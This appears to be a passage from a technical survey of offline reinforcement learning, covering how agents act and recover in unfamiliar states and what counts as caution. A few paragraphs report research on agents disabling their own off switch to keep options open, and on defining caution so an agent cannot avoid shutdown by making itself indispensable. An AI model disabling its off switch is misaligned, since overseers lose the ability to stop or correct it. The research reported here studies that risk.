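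Shifting the rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] subtracts 1 from each reward. In a task that never ends, this would lower every value by the same amount, 1/(1−γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99, and so would not change the agent's behaviour. The shift reverses the behaviour here only because the reward after death stays at 0.

Experiments with ordinary agents show the same tendency. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) studies a simulated pendulum that starts upright, with the episode ending early if it tilts too far. When the agent could only incur costs, this rule created a new local optimum in which the agent let the pendulum fall to avoid further costs. Adding a penalty for ending early, or a bonus for every step survived, made the problem easier to optimise.

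*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar effect in imitation learning when a classifier provides the rewards. The classifier is trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent gets a higher reward when its behaviour resembles the expert's. Early in training the two are easy to distinguish, so rewards tend to be negative, while ending an episode implicitly gives a reward of 0. Agents therefore often end episodes early instead of imitating the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by also learning a reward for the absorbing state that follows the end of an episode, so that the value of ending is learned from the expert's behaviour.

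Shorter episodes can easily look like progress. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents in the GoToDoor task finished faster with always-negative rewards than with rewards that could be positive or negative, but they succeeded less often. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this problem with a three-state task. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to the third and end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards ending episodes early does badly in the first and well in the second.

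*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) proposes a crude remedy, which is to give terminal states a low value whatever the other rewards are, even though the agent may then keep exploring after it has found a successful ending. In an unfamiliar passage, this rule would discourage a robot from crashing, but also from making a safe emergency stop if stopping ended the episode.

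The rewards in these studies came from tasks or classifiers, not from uncertainty penalties. The same arithmetic applies when a penalty makes the rewards negative, but the studies do not show how often offline agents behave this way. An offline agent would also have to learn that a crash ends the penalties, either from recorded crashes or from a model that predicts them.

### How much actions in new states matter

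The invariance proof does not show whether the unpenalised Q-values in u are good. They are badly wrong in the robot example, but only by construction. Park and colleagues provide evidence on how often an agent's actions in new states limit its performance, and on whether its Q-values can improve those actions.

One study considers three possible causes of poor performance: inaccurate values, a policy that makes poor use of accurate values, and a policy that generalises poorly to the states it meets in use. To separate the first two, it varied the amounts of data used to train the value function and the policy in eight environments, for a total of 15,488 runs. It also compared different policies trained from the same value function. On a walking robot with data from random exploration, a policy that imitated recorded actions, giving more weight to high-value ones, scored 99. A policy that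 directly increased the Q-value while staying close to the data scored 191. The second kind of policy performed about as well as the first or better in 15 of 16 comparisons. An agent's values therefore leave much of its behaviour undetermined, even where there are plenty of data.

For the third cause, they measured the average squared difference between the agent's action and that of a near-optimal expert on training states, recorded states held out from training, and states the agent visited in use. The experiments used two mazes, a kitchen and three robot-hand tasks. The agents first learned offline using implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids evaluating unrecorded actions, and then continued to learn by trial and error.

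In many of the tasks, further learning reduced the error on the states that the agents visited but not on training or held-out states. The error on visited states also best predicted performance. Park and colleagues conclude that current offline methods may already do about as well as they can on familiar states, and that performance often depends on how well the policy generalises to new ones.

This supports treating action choice in unfamiliar states as a separate problem, but Park and colleagues note that the measure can mislead when several very different actions are equally good. The states an agent visits also change as it learns, so its average error could fall partly because it reaches fewer difficult states, and the measure can't separate this from better action choice.

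One remedy that needs no new algorithm is to add different amounts of noise to an expert's actions while recording it. In tests on a maze and a pen-turning task, the noise made the data worse as examples but spread them over more states, including some that would otherwise have been unfamiliar. Agents generally did better with the wider coverage.

### Using Q-values to correct actions in use

If the designer cannot collect more data, the agent can use its Q-function at the moment of acting. Park and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The first, on-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX), takes the actor's proposed action and moves it a little in the direction that increases the learned Q-value:

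a ← a + β · ∇_a Q(s,a)

The Q-function stays fixed, and β sets the step size. The second method, test-time training, updates the actor itself on a mix of recorded states and states encountered during use. It also keeps the Q-function fixed and the actor close to the original policy.

Both methods beat ordinary IQL on many of eight tasks, often by a wide margin. They also often beat an agent that drew 16 actions from an imitation policy and took the one with the highest Q-value. In those tasks, the slopes of the learned Q-function must have pointed towards better actions reasonably often, so Q-values can contain useful information about actions away from the data.

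However, the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from unfamiliar states, because OPEX adjusts every action, including those in familiar states. The IQL agents had learned their policies through weighted imitation, which the earlier comparison showed makes poor use of the values, so correcting that weakness in familiar states alone could have improved the scores. The best step size may also be hard to know in advance. Park and colleagues used values of β from 0.0003 in the kitchen environment to 1 in two walking and running tasks.

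OPEX makes a small change to an action the actor has already proposed, so it can work with a Q-function that has a useful slope near that action but is far too high elsewhere. A greedy choice over all actions could pick one of the overestimated actions. In the robot example, though, any method that moves towards higher Q-values would move towards "press on", and subtracting the same penalty from every action's value would not change that direction, however large the penalty.

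Later work continues to separate choosing actions from learning values. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) leaves value learning in existing algorithms unchanged and studies how the actor should improve. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to improve the policy at the time of use. It also warns that model-based methods in general can exploit the model's errors when predicted paths leave the data.

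### The structure of pessimism

*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) tests whether the amount of pessimism matters in new situations. Its main example is a two-joint arm whose hand has to reach the centre of a circle. In training, the shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart, but in testing it can sit anywhere on the circle. Rotating the whole scene does not change which joint movements are best, so a good agent should treat rotated versions of a state alike.

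A greedy agent can provably choose optimally in the new positions, with high probability, however low its values are. This requires the pessimistic values to be the same in all four rotated versions of each training state. It also requires the best action's value to exceed every suboptimal action's value by a sufficient margin that does not depend on the amount of pessimism. A floor value shared by all actions would fail the second condition because it reduces the margin to zero.

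A second theorem shows that, in some problems, a mild penalty that does not respect the symmetry leads to poor choices in new positions even though the agent acts perfectly in training, while a far larger symmetric penalty does no harm. Weltevrede and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with the arm, where they varied the largest underestimate from 0.01 to 10, about ten times the highest possible return. With symmetric values, test performance stayed close to optimal once pessimism had passed a certain level. Performance with asymmetric values was never higher than with symmetric ones, and it fell as pessimism increased.

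The theorems assume infinitely wide networks trained to copy pessimistic values chosen in advance, rather than to learn them from rewards. In real offline learning, the penalties depend on which states and actions the data cover, and this coverage may not be symmetric. Weltevrede and colleagues suggest training the policy to act consistently across transformed versions of the same state, which generalised best in their tests with IQL and CQL. This requires the designer to know which transformations leave the right action unchanged. The delivery robot could use this method if the passage were a rotated copy of a corridor it knew, but not if the passage contained a staircase and none of the corridors did.

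## What counts as acting cautiously

An agent has to rank the cautious action above the others to act cautiously in an unfamiliar state u, so its designer must first decide which action is cautious. Researchers use "cautious" for several behaviours. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) treats recovering from an unfamiliar driving situation, adapting to it and flagging it for an expert as separate abilities. The table lists six meanings of caution, each with a test of the agent's behaviour in u.

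| Meaning | Test |
|---|---|
| Returning to familiar ground | The agent takes the action most likely to bring it to a familiar state within a set number of steps |
| Best worst case | The agent takes the action whose worst plausible outcome is least bad |
| Most certain outcome | The agent takes the action whose outcome varies least |
| Keeping options open | The agent avoids actions that would put states it can still reach out of its reach |
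| Asking for help or abstaining | The agent asks for help, or declines to act, more often than in familiar states |
| Slowing down to learn | The agent begins with slow, low-stakes actions and speeds up as its predictions improve |

An observer can check the last two from a record of what the agent did, but checking the other four also requires knowing what the agent's alternatives would have led to.

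The worst-case rule is the strictest. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) write in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a car that must never crash would never leave the garage. They recommend a family of measures that includes conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 10%. A smaller fraction brings CVaR closer to the worst case, and a fraction of 100% gives the ordinary average.

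*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar score, which counts only the worst half of an action sequence's predicted outcomes. The paper's other version subtracts a penalty proportional to the predicted probability of a catastrophe. This version needs training data that label catastrophes, because a catastrophe can occur while the reward is high, as when a car drives with its wheels on the kerb. Zhang and colleagues want the agent to act cautiously in unfamiliar environments rather than stay in familiar ones, so an agent can pass their test without passing the first one in the table.

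### Keeping a way back

Being able to return to familiar states is different from actually returning to them. A robot could explore an unknown passage for an hour while keeping a way back the whole time.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define this ability formally. An agent leaves a home state s₀, and at a random time T someone recalls it. The policy it follows on the way out is δ-safe if there is a single return policy for which

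Pr(the agent gets from its state at time T back to s₀) ≥ δ

The probability averages over everything the agent considers possible about its environment. With δ = 0.95, a recall must succeed at least 95% of the time.

Moldovan and Abbeel use small counterexamples to rule out three simpler definitions. A list of safe states is not enough, because a safe policy and an unsafe one can pass through the same state, take the same action there, and differ only in what they do next. Requiring that a way back exists is not enough either. If the route home is equally likely to be the upper or the lower path, and the wrong one is a trap, a way back certainly exists but the agent finds it only half the time.

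The third definition uses the average of all the environments the agent considers possible. If a door either always opens or never does, with equal probability, an agent behind it has a 50% chance of getting home, however often it tries. In the average environment, each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, so the predicted probability of getting home within ten attempts is 99.9%.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that an algorithm can check efficiently, which also rules out some safe policies.

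Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, consider an agent, such as a planetary rover, that knows where its actions lead but not which states are safe. The agent may enter a new state only if it meets three conditions:

1. The state is safe, judging by measurements nearby.
2. The agent can reach it in one step from the current safe set.
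3. The agent can get back to that set by passing only through safe states.

The first condition assumes that safety changes gradually. Suppose the rover needs a safety value above 5 and measures 10, with a measurement error of at most 1. If the value is known to change by at most 2 per metre, the rover can count every state less than 2 metres away as safe, since the value 2 metres away is at least 10 − 1 − 2·2 = 5.

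Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" unless the agent starts somewhere safe. Their rule applies to the decision to leave the safe set, which corresponds to the choice in the corridor. A robot that a passer-by has shoved into u is already outside that set. It could still rank its actions by the probability of returning to the set, but the ranking doesn't help it choose if that probability is the same for every action.

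Neither definition distinguishes small irreversible changes from large ones. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that a penalty for being unable to restore an earlier state is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. They propose a graded measure. R(x; s) is the reachability of s from x, which in the simplest version is the highest probability of ever getting there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline state, for instance the one that would have resulted from doing nothing:

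penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

If an action makes 3 of 100 states unreachable and doesn't affect the rest, the penalty is 0.03. Krakovna and colleagues tested this penalty in a gridworld where the agent has to push a box out of its way. Neither push is strictly reversible, but only one leaves the box stuck in a corner. The agent learned the better push with the graded penalty but not with the all-or-nothing penalty.

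### A car in its first snow

In the delivery robot's passage, most of the six tests rule out "press on", so it matters little which test is used. The choice matters more for a car that encounters snow for the first time, an example from *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021). The snow makes the road slippery and changes how it looks.

Suppose every road within the car's range is unfamiliar. The probability of returning to a familiar road is then zero for every action, so the first test, which compares actions by that probability, ends in a tie. A worst-case rule may still help. Every action could end in a collision, but a slow collision does less damage than a fast one, so the car should slow down.

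An agent that slows down to learn also acts cautiously at first. Zhang and colleagues compare this to driving an unfamiliar rental car, where an experienced driver starts at low speed and watches how the car responds. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) uses a collision penalty that depends on the robot's uncertainty, so the robot moves slowly in unfamiliar surroundings and speeds up as its uncertainty falls.

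To learn how much grip it has, though, the car must brake without being certain of the result. A car that always took the action with the most certain outcome might park at the roadside and never learn how much grip it has. It could be snowed in by morning, which would also fail the test of keeping options open. Driving slowly does not guarantee reversibility either. The car could creep down a hill that it cannot climb again, like the skier in Moldovan and Abbeel's paper who enters a valley without a lift.

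### An aircraft in flight

Doing nothing when unsure is cautious only where doing nothing is safe. An aircraft in unfamiliar weather, for example, would crash if it stopped or slowed down too far, because its wings need speed to provide lift.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally define an agent as cautious if shutting it down would never leave people worse off than a neutral level, meaning that expected human utility after a shutdown must be at least 0. They include this condition because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. An autopilot flying an aircraft with nobody able to take over fails this test however well it flies. The novice helicopter pilot in Moldovan and Abbeel's paper passes a similar test by staying low enough to land safely after switching off. The agent has to meet the condition before it climbs, and once it is high up,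 it can meet the condition again only by landing.

Keeping options open is more useful in the air, but it conflicts with learning. An aircraft that circles to observe the weather burns fuel, which reduces the number of airports it can reach. Flying straight to the nearest airport saves fuel but gives up the chance to find a safer one.

The graded penalty also has a problem here if its baseline is doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. The penalty then doesn't count coffee spilled in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. An aircraft would have the same problem on a larger scale. Following the road would be a better baseline for the car, but they note that this is hard to define without reference to the task.

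### A certain loss or a probable gain

The delivery robot can abandon its parcel, for a certain reward of −10, or cross an unfamiliar lobby, for a reward of 5 with 95% probability and −12 otherwise. Crossing averages 4.15. Under the worst-case rule, the robot abandons the parcel because −10 is better than −12. It also abandons the parcel under the rule that favors the most certain outcome. Under CVaR, the choice depends on what fraction of the worst outcomes is averaged. The worst 5% of crossings average −12, but the worst 10% average −3.5, so the robot crosses if the fraction is above about 5.7%.

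If the possible loss in the lobby were 9 instead of 12, crossing would be better whatever happened, and a robot that planned for the worst case would cross. A robot that considered only certainty would still abandon the parcel. Majumdar and Pavone show that a common compromise, adding the variance to the average loss, can fail in the same way. In their example, one controller loses 1, 2, 3 or 4 under four equally likely disturbances, and the other loses 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first never loses more than the second, but the robot picks the second because its score is lower, at 3.44 against 3.75.

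What counts as cautious also depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If the 95% is based on thousands of recorded crossings, the remaining uncertainty is due to chance, and driving slowly to gather information will not improve the estimate. If the 95% is a guess, a careful look into the lobby could change the decision.

### A help button that is sometimes disconnected

Asking for help seems to be the safest choice if help is available. In one task from Mohammedalamen and colleagues, the agent has to name a digit. Asking for help earns a reward of 1/20 if help is available and −11/9 if it is not, which is the same as the reward for the worst possible wrong answer. A blind guess earns −0.1 on average. A signal shows whether help is available. Without that signal, asking would beat guessing only if help were available more than about 88% of the time.

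Asking for help can fail when the agent needs it most, even if it works well on average. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. According to Fortune (2025), the safety expert Philip Koopman explained that autonomous vehicles generally stop and request remote assistance when they are unsure. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars normally treat such a signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first, a step Waymo had introduced "out of an abundance of caution". The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

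Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage knocked out cellular networks, and warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block rescue vehicles in a disaster. Waymo does not say how much of the congestion its cars caused, but its account shows how one event can make many agents request help at once and overload the people who respond.

Keeping options open can also work against human control. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable their own off switch, comparing each agent's options with those it would have had by doing nothing. Agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change in their options did not. The likely reason is that an agent has more options when nobody can switch it off.

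### Why robustness is not the same as caution

A robust agent chooses the action that does best under unfavourable assumptions. Mohammedalamen and colleagues point out that whether this produces cautious behaviour depends on which uncertainties the agent represents.

For example, suppose the delivery robot has an ensemble of three models and ranks each action by its lowest estimate. The estimates are 4, 5 and 6 for "return" and 8, 9 and 10 for "press on", so the robot presses on. This choice is robust across all three models, but none of them includes the −50. If a fourth model predicts a staircase in the passage and gives "press on" −50 and "return" 5, the same rule makes the robot return. If a fifth predicts that something has blocked the way back and gives "return" −60, the robot presses on again.

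Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that every risk measure in a broad class, including conditional value at risk (CVaR), equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. An agent that minimizes such a measure is therefore protected against the distributions in that set but may do badly under others.

In snow, a self-driving car that is uncertain only about where the lane markings are may steer carefully at full speed. It has no reason to slow down unless it is also uncertain about its grip. Mohammedalamen and colleagues model uncertainty about rewards but assume that the agent knows where its actions lead, so their method does not cover the loss of grip in their opening example. More data can increase caution, because the agent may need it to learn that a cautious action is reliable. With only 1% of the training images, their robust agents did not turn to the help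 action.

### What a state's value leaves out

All six tests compare actions, which V(u) alone cannot do. The missing information could come from four sources:

- A model of where actions lead would let the agent estimate its chances of returning and see which options each action would close off. The model has to be reasonably accurate in u, where the agent has little or no data.
- Uncertainty about each action would support the worst-case and certainty rules and show the agent what it could usefully learn. It helps only if it covers the dangers that matter.
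- A known safe action would spare the agent the comparison. Stopping might serve for a delivery robot, but an aircraft needs something else.
- A mentor, meaning a trusted human or policy that can take over, could choose for the agent. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) argues that an agent in a fully general environment needs some such outside guidance, but that the mentor only has to know one safe action and need not recognise every catastrophic one.

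## Going back to familiar states

Several offline methods try to make an agent return to familiar states after it reaches states outside the dataset. Some shape the value estimates so that familiar states have higher values than unfamiliar ones, and rely on the agent to choose actions that lead back to them. Others train the policy directly by slightly displacing recorded states and rewarding actions that undo the displacement.

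### Lowering the values of unfamiliar states

In *Dealing with the Unknown*, Li and colleagues build on CQL, which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions in familiar states. Their method, PessORL, also lowers the values of unfamiliar states. It chooses the Q-function that minimises

ε · [ average V(s) for s from f − average V(s) for s from the data ] + CQL's penalty + ½ · average (Q(s,a) − target)²

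V(s) is the average Q-value of the actions the current policy picks in s, and ε sets the strength of the new term. The distribution f favours unfamiliar states, so the first average pushes their values down, while the second pushes the values of recorded states back up.

To build f, Li and colleagues train five dynamics models on the data. For each sampled state, they use the policy to choose actions and measure how much the models' predictions of the next state differ. They weight each state by this disagreement times exp(V(s)), so the penalty concentrates on states that are both unfamiliar and highly valued. If two states produce equal disagreement but have values of 9 and 5, the state with value 9 gets about 55 times as much weight.

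In the robot tasks, the sampled states come from within ten standard deviations of the average recorded state. PessORL therefore trains values in states outside the dataset, which CQL never does. The detector seems to matter, because a version that ignored disagreement scored lower than plain CQL in two tests.

### Why lower values need not lead back

Li and colleagues claim that the resulting values help an agent "avoid or even recover from" unfamiliar states. They support this mainly with a theorem that, if ε is large enough, the average learned value is lower over f than over the data.

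The theorem compares two averages, so a single unfamiliar state can still have a higher value than the average familiar state. Suppose f gives equal weight to two unfamiliar states with values of −30 and 10, and familiar states have an average value of 8. The unfamiliar average is −10, which is below 8 as the theorem requires, but the agent would still prefer the second unfamiliar state to a typical familiar one.

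A companion theorem establishes that the learned V(s) is a lower bound on the true value in every state, provided that ε is small enough relative to the strength of CQL's penalty and that the agent knows the exact rewards and transitions. When the agent has to estimate them from data, the guarantee covers only recorded states and actions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no such bound is possible outside the data.

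A low V(u) can be enough for avoidance, but recovery also requires values that rise towards the data and a Q-function that reflects which action leads to higher-value states.

Suppose the delivery robot in the passage has learned values of −7 one metre nearer the corridor, −11 where it stands and −15 one metre further in, so the values rise towards the data. If the Bellman equation held in the passage, "return" would be worth −7 and "press on" −15, and the robot would go back. But the update runs only on recorded transitions, and none of those start in the passage. The Q-values where the robot stands can therefore remain at −15 for "return", −18 for "stop" and −11 for "press on". These still give V(u) = −11, but they make the robot press on towards lower values.

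PessORL trains five dynamics models but uses them only to measure how much their predictions disagree. A designer could also use the models when the robot acts, to predict the state after each action and choose the action whose predicted state has the highest value. This would work only if the predictions were right in the passage.

### A penalty that depends on the policy

PessORL's state term is not purely a state-level penalty, so the proof that a common penalty cancels out does not settle what it does. The appendix of the paper derives the update for Q-values stored in a table. Write p(s) for the frequency of state s in the data and p(a|s) for the frequency of action a in s. Then:

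new Q(s,a) = target − ε · (f(s) − p(s)) / p(s) · π(a|s) / p(a|s) − α · ( π(a|s) / p(a|s) − 1 )

The last term is CQL's, and the new middle term contains the same ratio, π(a|s) / p(a|s).

Suppose instead that a few recordings in the example continue through u and show the three actions equally often. Let f(u) be five times p(u) and ε be 1, without CQL's term. If the policy presses on 80% of the time and picks each of the other actions 10% of the time, the penalties are 9.6 for "press on" and 1.2 for each of the others. The values become −0.6 for "press on", 3.8 for "return" and 0.8 for "stop", so the robot returns.

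This happened because the policy favoured "press on" more than the data did. The danger had no effect on the result. If the policy had chosen "return" 80% of the time, "return" would have lost 9.6 and "press on" would have ranked first by a wide margin. If the policy had matched the recorded frequencies, every action would have lost 4 and their order would not have changed.

The formula also breaks down in a state absent from the data, where p(s) = 0. Nothing there counteracts the penalty, so values stored in a table would fall without limit. A neural network restrains this fall because it shares parameters between states, but Li and colleagues still found that a fixed ε made the values too low and caused the policy to fail.

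They therefore adjust ε automatically. They take a smooth maximum of the values over sampled states, weighted by disagreement, and ε drops to zero once this maximum exceeds the average value in the data by less than a set budget. The budget is 0 for Hopper, 10 for the other three walking robots and 20 for the robot-hand tasks. With a budget above 0, the penalty can switch off while some unfamiliar states still have higher values than the average familiar one.

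### How PessORL performed

The closest test of recovery uses two mazes. Li and colleagues collected about 1,000 expert routes, all from the same start to the same goal, then tested agents from random starting points. PessORL earned higher returns than CQL and the other methods in both mazes. These agents choose the action with the highest Q-value, so the extra term must have improved some of their choices away from the recorded route. The theorem does not explain how, and the returns do not show whether the agents first rejoined the route or found their own way to the goal.

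On standard benchmarks, PessORL scored higher than CQL on 22 of 24 datasets, though often by less than the variation between runs. On medium Hopper data it scored 76.39 against CQL's 63.04. On expert Cheetah data it scored 71.33, below both CQL at 80.19 and behaviour cloning at 94.22. Li and colleagues blame excessive pessimism for the weak results on expert data. Benchmark scores combine avoidance, recovery and ordinary skill, so they cannot show which of these improved.

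Li and colleagues also checked whether the term had its intended effect by subtracting the average value in the data from the highest value of any state. On medium Hopper data, this gap stayed at or below zero. The maximum over all states can't be lower than the average over some of them, so they presumably took the maximum over only sampled states. The check measures values, not what the robot did in an unfamiliar state.

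The link from values to behaviour is weaker for the walking robots and robot hands than in the mazes, because an actor network picks their actions and PessORL trains that network only on recorded states.

### Training the policy on displaced states

State deviation correction (SDC) trains the actor for such situations. The dataset contains no examples of recovery, so SDC creates them. It adds random noise to a recorded state s to get a displaced state ŝ, then trains the actor to choose an action in ŝ that would bring the agent to where the recorded behaviour went after s.

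As Mao and colleagues describe it, SDC uses two learned models: a dynamics model M and a transition model N, which predicts the states that usually follow s in the data. The policy π is then trained to minimise

average distance between M(· | ŝ, π(ŝ)) and N(· | s)

The distance compares two probability distributions and is small if the agent's action in the displaced state leads to the same next states as the recorded behaviour in the original state. The term does not stop the critic from overrating unfamiliar actions, so SDC also needs CQL's penalty.

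Predicting the next state can be hard when a state consists of many measurements or a camera image. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this step. Their method, out-of-sample state recovery (OSR), uses an inverse dynamics model I(a | s, s′), which predicts the action that took the agent from s to s′. Training has three steps:

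1. Copy every recorded transition and add a little noise to its first state, leaving the action and the next state unchanged.
2. Train the inverse model on the originals and the noisy copies.
3. Train the policy to choose the actions that the inverse model predicts, in displaced states as well as recorded ones.

Jiang and colleagues prove that matching the inverse model produces the same policy as matching the recorded next states, under some continuity assumptions and for a bounded range of actions. The method therefore has the same goal as SDC but does not use a forward model.

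The noisy copies contain a small error, however. Suppose a robot at position 0 took a step of 1 and reached position 1. If noise moves the start to 0.2, the correct step is 0.8, but the copy is still labeled 1. The inverse model can learn the correction from other recordings in which a step of 0.8 covered a distance of 0.8. If every recording shows a step of 1, the model predicts 1 whatever the displacement, and the robot stays 0.2 ahead of where it should be.

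A variant called OSR-v trains the critic instead. In each displaced state, it lowers the Q-values of the actions the policy picks and raises those of the actions the inverse model predicts. If the inverse model predicted "return" in the passage, OSR-v would raise the value of "return" relative to that of "press on". Value estimates can therefore support recovery if training identifies which action's value to raise, which PessORL's state term does not do.

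### Robots knocked off course

Jiang and colleagues tested OSR by disturbing simulated robots with 5, 10 or 20 steps of random motor commands. The commands had a magnitude of only 0.001, so if they replaced the policy's commands, the motors were practically off during the disturbance. All agents had learned from medium-expert data. The table shows how much of their normal score they lost after the 20-step disturbance.

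| Robot | CQL | SDC | OSR | OSR-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 51.0% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| Walker | 47.3% | 9.2% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| Cheetah | 32.5% | 17.8% | 3.2% | 19.5% |

Since SDC and OSR both include CQL's penalty, much of their advantage over CQL probably comes from the recovery training. After the shortest disturbance, SDC lost at most 2.5% and OSR at most 1.5%, so the difference between them mattered only when the robot had moved further from its normal course. This test forces the robot into unfamiliar states however well it would otherwise avoid them, so it is better evidence of recovery than a standard benchmark.

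### Returning to good states: the SCAS objective

Returning to familiar states helps little if those states are bad. Mao and colleagues therefore want the agent to return to states that are both familiar and valuable. Their method, SCAS, combines state correction with action suppression, and its objective follows in four steps.

**Choose a target.** Let N(s′|s) be the distribution of recorded next states. SCAS looks for a new distribution N* that maximises

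α · average V(s′) under N* − KL(N* ‖ N)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far N* departs from N. It is infinite if N* gives any weight to a next state that never follows s in the data. Setting the derivative for each s′ to zero gives

α · V(s′) − log N*(s′|s) − 1 + log N(s′|s) + ν = 0

where ν is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for N* gives

N*(s′|s) = N(s′|s) · exp(α · V(s′)) / Z(s)

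Z(s) is the sum of the numerators over all s′. With α = 0, the target is the recorded distribution. The experiments use α = 5, which gives a next state about 148 times the weight of an equally common alternative whose value is 1 lower.

**Match it from the displaced state.** The policy should make its next state after ŝ follow N*, so SCAS minimises

KL(N* ‖ M) = Σ N*(s′|s) · log N*(s′|s) − Σ N*(s′|s) · log M(s′ | ŝ, π(ŝ))

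The policy affects only the second sum. Substituting the formula for N* turns the problem into maximising

average over recorded s′ of [ exp(α · V(s′)) / Z(s) ] · log M(s′ | ŝ, π(ŝ))

The recorded next states are already samples from N, so SCAS does not need SDC's transition model.

The sum Z(s) is hard to estimate, so Mao and colleagues replace it with exp(α · V(s)). This changes how much each recorded state counts in training, but not which of its next states the policy should favor.

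**Simplify the model.** SCAS uses a dynamics model that predicts a single next state and a policy that picks a single action. The logarithm then becomes a negative squared error, and the recovery loss is

average of exp( α · (V(s′) − V(s)) ) · ‖ M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′ ‖²

The policy minimises this loss while maximising its Q-value in recorded states. For the robot displaced to 0.2, the loss is lowest when the predicted next position is 1. With a correct dynamics model, the policy therefore learns the right step, 0.8, even if nobody recorded it.

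Mao and colleagues prove that, when ŝ = s and values are stored in a table, the best policy under the recovery objective takes only recorded actions. This is why SCAS can work without CQL's penalty. In their experiments, the Q-values of SDC and OSR diverged without that penalty.

The last simplification has a drawback, because the average minimises squared error. If recordings pass a pillar on the left and on the right equally often, with equally valuable results, the loss is lowest when the robot aims for the middle, where the pillar is. If one side gives better results, the target moves towards that side but is still an average.

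### When the recovery target is itself unfamiliar

The value weights also make recovery depend on estimates that may be wrong. In the delivery robot's data, u is the recorded next state after the shortcut, so it is a legitimate destination under N even though the dataset contains no action taken there.

Suppose 2 of 100 recordings from s take the shortcut and the other 98 lead to a corridor state worth 8. Without a pessimistic penalty, V(u) is 9. With α = 5, the target distribution gives u a weight of 2 · 148, against 98 for the corridor, or about 75% of the total. Training would teach a robot displaced near s to "recover" into the dangerous passage.

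If a penalty lowers V(u) to −11, the weight on u falls almost to zero. Pessimism here helps determine which state a recovery policy returns to.

### Evidence for SCAS

Mao and colleagues compared SCAS with other methods on D4RL, using one set of parameters for every dataset. On 12 datasets of walking robots, SCAS scored a total of 810, compared with 719 for IQL, 715 for SDC and 607 for OSR. On six mazes with a four-legged robot, SCAS scored a total of 411, compared with 392 for IQL, 289 for SDC and 185 for OSR.

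These rankings depend heavily on who ran the experiments. On the medium-replay Hopper data, OSR scored 42.1 in tests by Mao and colleagues but 96.7 in its own paper, while SDC scored 94.8 in their tests and 48.2 in the OSR paper. Comparing the same method with and without the SCAS term is safer. Adding the term raised CQL's total on nine datasets from 678 to 756 and IQL's from 692 to 730. In the mazes, setting α to zero made SCAS clearly worse, so the preference for valuable states contributed to its performance.

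Mao and colleagues tested how agents handle disturbances by adding noise to their actions for a varying number of steps. SCAS scored higher than CQL, TD3BC and SDC at every level of disturbance, and its score fell less as the level rose. The comparison did not include OSR.

In another experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal in an open 3-by-5 rectangle. Mao and colleagues deleted from the training data every transition that touched one quarter of the rectangle, then started the robot at random points in that quarter. SCAS took 22.8 steps on average to leave it, compared with 37.7 for IQL, and scored 572 compared with IQL's 335.

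This is more direct evidence of recovery than a benchmark provides, but the robot may have learned to navigate better rather than to return to familiar states. The goal lay just beyond the inner corner of the removed region, so a robot that headed straight for the goal would also have left the region quickly.

The noise used in training was also far too small to reach most of the removed quarter. Its standard deviation was 0.003, while the quarter measured 1.5 by 2.5. The scaling of the states may change the exact ratio, but most of the starting points still lay far beyond any displaced state used in training. The policy must have extended what it learned near the data to the rest of the quarter, which is easier on an open map than in a building with stairs.

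### Rewarding a return to denser data

SDC, OSR and SCAS all aim for particular recorded next states. Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is too strict, because any well-recorded state nearby would do. Their method, density-aware safety perception (DASP), maximises

average log d(s′) for s′ after the policy's action in ŝ

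where d(s′) is the density of the data around s′. An action that leads to an area with three times the density gains log 3, or about 1.1. A cap limits the reward once the density is high enough, so the agent has no reason to seek out the most common state of all.

One set of networks both predicts the next state and scores its density. An encoder compresses the current state and action into a short code, and a second encoder compresses the next state into another. Training makes the two codes agree. A decoder reconstructs the next state from the code. The density score is high when the reconstruction is accurate and the code is typical of the data.

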